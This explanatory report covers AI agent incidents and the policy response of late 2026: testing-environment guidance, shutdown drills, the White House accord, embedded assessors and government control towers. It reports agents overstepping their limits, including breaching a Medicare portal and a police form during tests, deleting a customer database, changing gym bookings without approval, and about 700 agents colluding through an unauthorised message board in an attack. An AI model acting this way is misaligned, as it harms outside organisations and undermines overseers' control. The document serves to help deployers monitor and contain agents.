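The suspension could leave deployers with less evidence of how a new model behaves on real sites, so they would have to gather more of it in their own gradual rollouts. Developers compare models using public tests of web search, which normally run on the live internet. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and taken others offline. An offline copy of a website protects the site's owner, but it may lack the broken pages and unclear messages that led Claude to improvise.

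### What deployers can learn from a laboratory's tests

The table compares how long people took to discover three of the incidents and tell those affected.

| Incident | Who was using the agent | Time until discovery | Time until the affected organisation was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 24 April | A customer | By the next day | It was PocketOS's own agent |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, in an evaluation | 54 days | 84 days |
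| Philadelphia police form, 18 July | Anthropic, in an evaluation | 72 days | 81 days |

PocketOS noticed sooner largely because the agent had damaged something PocketOS needed. An agent that misuses an outsider's website may still finish its task and give its operator a satisfactory answer. The retailer would notice within hours if its support agent deleted the order database, but it might take months to learn that the agent had been submitting false damage claims on the courier's website, since each claim would bring in money and close a complaint. The retailer would find out sooner if it checked the log of outgoing requests as well as looking for the agent's mistakes in its own systems.

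The laboratories' incidents are a poor guide to how often a support agent will misbehave. Laboratories run a great many tests, some with safeguards off and some on tasks that no agent can complete. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. A retailer mostly gives its agent tasks that can be completed, with a few narrow tools instead of an open browser.

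They are more informative about the kinds of failure to expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a released model when it sent the false tip. One of the two cases of data behind a fee came from a researcher's ordinary use of Claude inside Anthropic, not from an evaluation. The pattern also matches experiments by Lee and colleagues, in which agents broke more rules when instructed to see a task through. A customer's agent can meet the same situation whenever a page fails to load or a colleague's approval doesn't arrive. The retailer can reduce the pressure by giving its agent an acceptable way to fail, such as a tool that passes the case to an employee, and by counting a correct refusal as a success in its tests.

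The incidents also show a gap in advice for deployers. Limited permissions mainly protect the deployer's systems and its customers' data. The Philadelphia police and Services Australia had no contract with the laboratories and no access to the agents' logs or stop controls. They had to rely on their own defences, which worked in one case and failed in the other, and on the laboratories' willingness to notify them. A deployer whose agent uses outside websites should therefore decide in advance who will contact the owner of an affected site, and keep enough records to explain what the agent did.

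### What the counts and surveys measure

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figures cover every kind of AI, including faked videos and chatbots, and end before any of the incidents described here. They come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends heavily on press coverage. Its entry on PocketOS, for instance, reproduces a news article about Crane's post, so the deletion might never have been recorded if Crane had said nothing. An error that a company keeps quiet about, such as paying 500 refunds by mistake, is even less likely to appear.

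A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or tasks completed, and a count of incidents doesn't have one. If AI use had tripled during the year while incidents rose by 55%, the rate of incidents per use would have fallen by almost half, but if use had grown by only a tenth, the rate would have risen by about 41%. Better reporting could also raise the count without any change in the systems. In autumn 2026, for example, OpenAI's new framework added cases to the public record that had mostly happened in May and June.

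Surveys of companies don't depend on headlines. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of enterprises reported an incident related to AI agents. Some of the Alliance's members sell security products and have a commercial interest in a high figure. The phrase "agent-related incident" is also broad enough to cover both losing customer data and catching an agent opening the wrong folder, and the 65% figure doesn't separate the two.

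The survey figure also doesn't show how likely a particular agent is to fail, which can't be worked out without knowing how many agents each enterprise runs. If incidents are independent and every enterprise has ten agents, a 10% chance of an incident for each agent would give a figure of about 65%. With 100 agents per enterprise, a chance of only about 1% for each would give the same figure. The retailer, with one support agent, therefore can't estimate its own risk from the survey.

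Anthropic's search of its records found four cases in 481 million transcripts, a rate of about one in 120 million. All four came from tests built by one partner, so this average doesn't describe the rate in those tests or in the other transcripts. If, for example, 100,000 of the transcripts had come from that partner, the rate among them would have been one in 25,000, almost 5,000 times higher. The search also looked for only one serious kind of event. Anthropic found the further cases it published in October as it looked at more transcripts and at milder behaviour.

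None of these figures can show whether following a framework reduces harm. That would require comparing similar deployers that do and don't follow it, using the same method to find incidents in both groups. If the methods differed, the comparison could even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose two retailers each have ten incidents in a year. One keeps the logs that the frameworks recommend and discovers nine, while the other keeps poor logs and discovers two. A survey would record more than four times as many incidents at the retailer with better logs.

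## New rules, audits and testing guidance, September to December 2026

After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of their tests, governments paid more attention to the companies that develop and test models. Between September and early December 2026, Australia published advice on harnesses and testing, six American companies signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI let in outside assessors. Almost all of this was voluntary. The binding measures applied mainly to government bodies, so the retailer had few new duties by December, although some of the advice would suit its support agent.

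### Australia's advice on harnesses, misalignment and testing

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which published the Five Eyes guidance in May, first wrote about harnesses as a way to get more out of a model. In July, it told organisations that a capable harness running mid-tier models can match the results of the best models in cyber security. It mentioned Microsoft's MDASH, a harness in which more than 100 specialised agents look for software flaws, debate them and prove that an attacker could use them.

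In September, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance on how the harness affects an agent's security, governance and operational risk. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the agency urges organisations to put controls in the harness. Its advice is a blunter version of what David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nine months earlier.

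The July advice also strengthens the case for retesting an agent after a change to its harness, even if the model stays the same.

ASD's *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, an alert from September, advises on reducing the risk from agents that pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted. A month earlier, the agency had explained the problem with a much smaller case than the Medicare breach, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period (ASD, 2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) explains that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention.

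Deployers can learn more from the gym incident than from a laboratory's hacking test, because it involved an everyday errand and apparently no attacker. The customer who lost a place had never agreed to deal with an agent. The gym may share the blame, since a booking system that lets one customer remove another probably has a permission fault. The retailer should check its website for similar faults, because customers' agents will use it too.

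#### Advice on testing environments

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, is mainly for senior leaders whose organisations test what models and agents can do in cyber security. It focuses on tests where an agent can run code, use tools, hold credentials or reach a network, and on tests where the model's safeguards are reduced or switched off.

The agency advises testers to begin with threat modelling, working out how an agent could misuse each tool, permission and network connection. They should then contain the agent, limit its permissions and give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. People should oversee the test, with a plan for incidents and a way to isolate systems or stop the work. The agency also wants operators to test the emergency shutdown.

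ASD warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's misconfigured tests had shown the danger of trusting a prompt, because Claude's instructions wrongly described its environment as a simulation without internet access.

The American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed practices for testers on 16 October. These include single-use infrastructure, a strict allowlist for network access and a monitored gateway for any traffic the test needs, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task requires. The retailer could use this idea in live operation by adding a fake order that belongs to no customer. If the agent opened that order, something would have gone wrong with its permissions or instructions.

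The American agencies want operators to check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and stop mechanisms work before restarting an agent after a shutdown. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk before a test begins or resumes, which gives someone a reason to ask whether an environment described as isolated actually is.

The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls and that nobody instructed it to take. The definition excludes prompt injection because an attacker's instruction counts as an instruction. If a prompt injection in a gift note caused the retailer's agent to refund a stranger, that would be an ordinary security incident. The definition is therefore too narrow for deciding which events the retailer's staff should report.

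#### Where testing meets production

ASD's November publication excludes production environments, the live systems where agents do real work. Its May guidance covers them. A deployer that has secured its test environment may still have a live agent with broad permissions and no working stop control.

Testers can also reach live systems by accident. Suppose the retailer runs its 300 past conversations through a new model five times each, with a copy of the order database but the real email tool. The model could send 1,500 messages to real customers about complaints that staff settled months ago. Before testing, the retailer should replace every tool that affects outsiders, including email, payments and the courier's website.

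A company that buys its tests from a specialist has less control over how those tests are configured. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular, an evaluation company, attributed the incidents its customers had disclosed to one faulty test scenario. In a test for OpenAI, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. The commentary recommends that buyers secure a right to find out later whether their own tests used a faulty configuration. The evaluator can tell them only if it has recorded the version and settings used in each run.

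#### How to test a shutdown

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The retailer could run one like this:

1. Staff start ten test conversations and a complaint-counting script, with payments and outgoing email disabled.
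2. An employee uses the stop control while the agent is in the middle of several tasks.
3. Another employee tries the agent's credentials on the order and refund services, which should refuse them.
4. Staff check the services' own logs for anything the agent, its helpers or its scheduled jobs did after the stop.
5. They look for unfinished work, such as a customer who has received a promise of a refund but no money.

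The third step matters most because it works whether or not the model follows instructions. An agent that replies "I have stopped" may still have a valid token, and a script it started earlier may still be running.

According to the commentary, agents must be tested together. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then joined the attack. OpenAI was running research systems with reduced safeguards, and the retailer runs nothing on that scale. But even two helper agents can pass work to each other, so a drill that stops only the main agent could leave a helper active.

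### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
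- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the company's teams and the outside auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

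Deadlines followed on 3 December. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor can assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", in the accord's words, and the company itself decides how they are intended to operate. A company that planned to review its test transcripts quarterly could pass such an audit even though an agent might misbehave for three months before anyone noticed.

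The accord is the best guide to what the standards may contain. It covers cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems they shouldn't. But it sets no thresholds and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single way of testing. A useful minimum standard would be specific enough for an auditor to determine that a company had failed it, such as a deadline for detecting unexpected internet access during a test. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, so even a one-week deadline would be demanding.

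#### Whether the accord reaches customers' agents

The six companies committed to monitoring models "during training and deployment", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Deployment presumably includes models that customers use, so the commitment covers the model behind the retailer's agent if one of the six supplies it. It doesn't cover the retailer's harness, permissions or refund tool. If the retailer runs an open model from a Chinese developer, the accord doesn't cover the model either.

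The promise also covers some harms better than others. If the support agent bypassed a block on the courier's website, it would be accessing a system in an unintended way, which the supplier ought to be monitoring for. But if it paid 500 undeserved refunds through its own tool, every access would be authorised, so the supplier would have little reason to notice.

Closer monitoring by a supplier could also affect the retailer's customers, whose messages pass through the supplier's systems. The retailer should find out how long the supplier keeps those messages and who can read them, and may need to change its privacy notice.

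A voluntary accord is a defensible starting point. The companies agreed to it within months of the incidents, and the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had kept the promises might also face ordinary claims for misleading them. But outsiders can't enforce the accord. Services Australia couldn't use it to demand faster notice of a breach, and it sets no deadline for telling an affected organisation.

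### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the December deadlines were set, two signatories had already gone further than the accord requires. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

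OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors need broad access because serious misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 contains an unauthorised action, an assessor who reads 1,000 random transcripts has only about a 10% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require reading about 30,000, which is more than a small team can read closely. An assessor who can search the whole archive, question engineers and see which alerts the staff dismissed has a much better chance.

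In its 5 November assessment of Anthropic's research, METR concluded that AI was speeding up the company's work. It separately wrote that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated this. METR had the right to publish that criticism, which a company with a veto might have suppressed. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers had to take much of the basis for METR's judgement on trust.

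A company may have to redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It can reduce the damage by letting the assessor state how much the company removed and whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Delays need similar treatment, because a three-month delay could make a report useless to a deployer whose supplier replaces the model in the meantime.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, supervisors who work inside a bank. The comparison fits their daily access, but bank examiners also have legal authority, and a bank can't end the supervision because it dislikes the findings. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. These arrangements are still better than inspections limited to documents the company picked.

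The published reports give the retailer extra evidence about the model it buys. The retailer should check which version the assessors examined and whether they tested the released product or an internal one with fewer safeguards. An assessment at OpenAI will not show whether the retailer has limited refunds.

### The United Arab Emirates' control tower

The United Arab Emirates requires every federal AI agent to connect to a "control tower", which logs the agent's actions and reasoning so that people and AI systems can audit them continuously, according to McMullen in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. The country aims to move half of federal services and operations to AI within two years, and its first agents already work in areas from tax audits to customer support. McMullen heads AmanTrue, which sells security infrastructure for agents, and so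 has a commercial interest in governments buying it.

Australia recommends similar measures but does not require them. In June, the country's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) published an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the addendum recommends centralised "control towers" and auditable records of decisions. The addendum also covers how to securely decommission agents along with their memory, tools and logs.

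#### What a central log is good for

A compulsory connection to the tower helps to solve the problem of unregistered agents. If agents can reach government systems only through the tower, officials have a reasonably complete list of what is running and one place from which to revoke an agent's access. The list is a sensible start, given that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them, as officials from several countries wrote in *Governing with agentic AI*.

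A central log can also reveal patterns that no single ministry would see. Suppose one supplier's model begins to misread dates after an update. The tax office notices three odd letters and the licensing office notices four, and each treats them as clerical errors. An auditor with access to the central log could see that all seven have the same cause.

The log is also outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it, provided they can't edit what they have sent. McMullen wants an agent's record to be signed at each step so that an auditor can verify it without trusting the agent or its supplier. She cites the Medicare breach, in which the Australian government depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. A control tower would not have helped there, because the agent belonged to OpenAI and would never have connected to one. Services Australia needed good logs on its own portal.

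#### The risks of putting everything in one place

Logs of agents' actions and reasoning contain a great deal about the people they serve. The tax agent's log might include someone's income, and the support agent's log might include that person's complaint about a medical bill. A thief who got into the tower, or an official with access and a bad motive, could combine these records, whereas copying one agency's records would reveal only some of this information.

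McMullen argues that a system should confirm the one fact a decision needs without sharing the whole record. Governments could apply this to the tower. Each agency would keep its detailed logs and send the tower only the agent's identity and authority, the type of action, the time, and a digital fingerprint of the full entry. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the entry, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the text. An auditor with a good reason could then request the entry and confirm that it was unchanged. Automatic searches across agencies would be harder, so the tower would be less able to detect patterns.

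Depending on one system is a separate problem, because even a tower that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If agents have to stop whenever they lose the connection, an outage halts every federal service that depends on them. If they carry on, nobody is watching them, and an attacker has a reason to cause an outage. A compromise is to let agents continue with reversible work and store their logs locally, while payments and other irreversible actions wait.

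Somebody also has to act on the alerts. If the agents take a million actions a day and the auditing software wrongly flags one in a thousand, officials get 1,000 false alarms daily. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for about ten employees, not counting the time spent on real faults. Understaffed reviewers would probably start to dismiss alerts as quickly as programmers approved their coding agents' requests.

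For a disputed tax decision, the figures the agent read and the commands it sent are stronger evidence than its recorded reasoning.

### What had legal force by December

| Measure | Who has to follow it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASD's publications; the American practices for incidents | Nobody | Published |
| White House accord | Six companies, by promise only | First deadline on 31 December |
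| Outside assessors | The companies and assessors, under their own agreements | Announced in October and November |
| UAE control tower | Federal bodies that run agents | Connection is compulsory |
| Australian AI law | AI developers, if parliament passes it | Bill planned for 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Larger businesses that use the technology for significant decisions | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |

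#### Australia

The Australian government can already impose security rules on its own agencies. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the head of each government entity must follow any direction that the department's secretary issues. These directions don't apply to OpenAI or to a private retailer.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The regulator would enforce mandatory safety standards for developers and evaluate models itself, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent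 harm by an AI system. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It would require evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

HeadTopics describes the OpenAI agent as having broken no current law, but it reports that police said only that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Whether existing law covers such a breach is therefore less settled than the political case for a new offence suggests.

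Compulsory reporting is probably the most useful part of the plan. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose a breach by one of their agents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. The government hasn't settled the deadline. The Medicare breach was discovered after 54 days, and Services Australia heard about it after 84. A deadline of three days from discovery would have cut the 84 days to 57, but a reporting deadline can't shorten the time before discovery. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This gives them less reason to keep quiet, but it could also excuse careless testing if the protection is too broad.

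Better evaluations might catch more of these problems before release. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that tests should examine the path an agent takes as well as whether it finishes the task (*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). Singapore's IMDA gives deployers similar advice.

In Australia, consumer law may give deployers new duties, which would affect a Sydney retailer sooner than any rule on frontier models. In July, ministers set out their priorities in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*, a note by the law firm Gadens, advises businesses that use AI, including autonomous purchasing agents, with consumers to prepare for possible new obligations.

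#### Britain and the United States

Britain had no AI bill comparable to Australia's plan. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated bill.

The NCSC gave British deployers interim advice in August. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC tells organisations always to run agents in a robust sandbox and to be able to "pull the plug" at once. It also asks them to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to identify. The retailer could do this by including its name and a contact address in each request its agent sends to the courier, so that the courier would know whom to contact if the agent misbehaved.

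In the United States, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses it alongside the blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published the same week. Neither is law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in the November elections. Afterward, the newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

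#### California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules come from its privacy regulator and apply to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or personal data. From 1 January 2027, these businesses have duties when they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision about someone. Significant decisions include those on jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending. The rules don't mention agents, but they can cover an agent that makes such a decision.

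The business has to explain the technology to people before using it on them. In many cases, it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Anyone affected can ask how the system reached its decision. The business will have little to tell them if the agent kept only the final result, so it needs logs of how the agent reached it.

A refund for a broken mug is unlikely to count as a significant decision. If the retailer offered instalment plans and used an agent to decide who qualified, that decision probably would. The retailer could avoid the rules by having an employee make the decision, but the employee must understand the agent's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. An employee who clears 60 applications an hour would struggle to meet these requirements.
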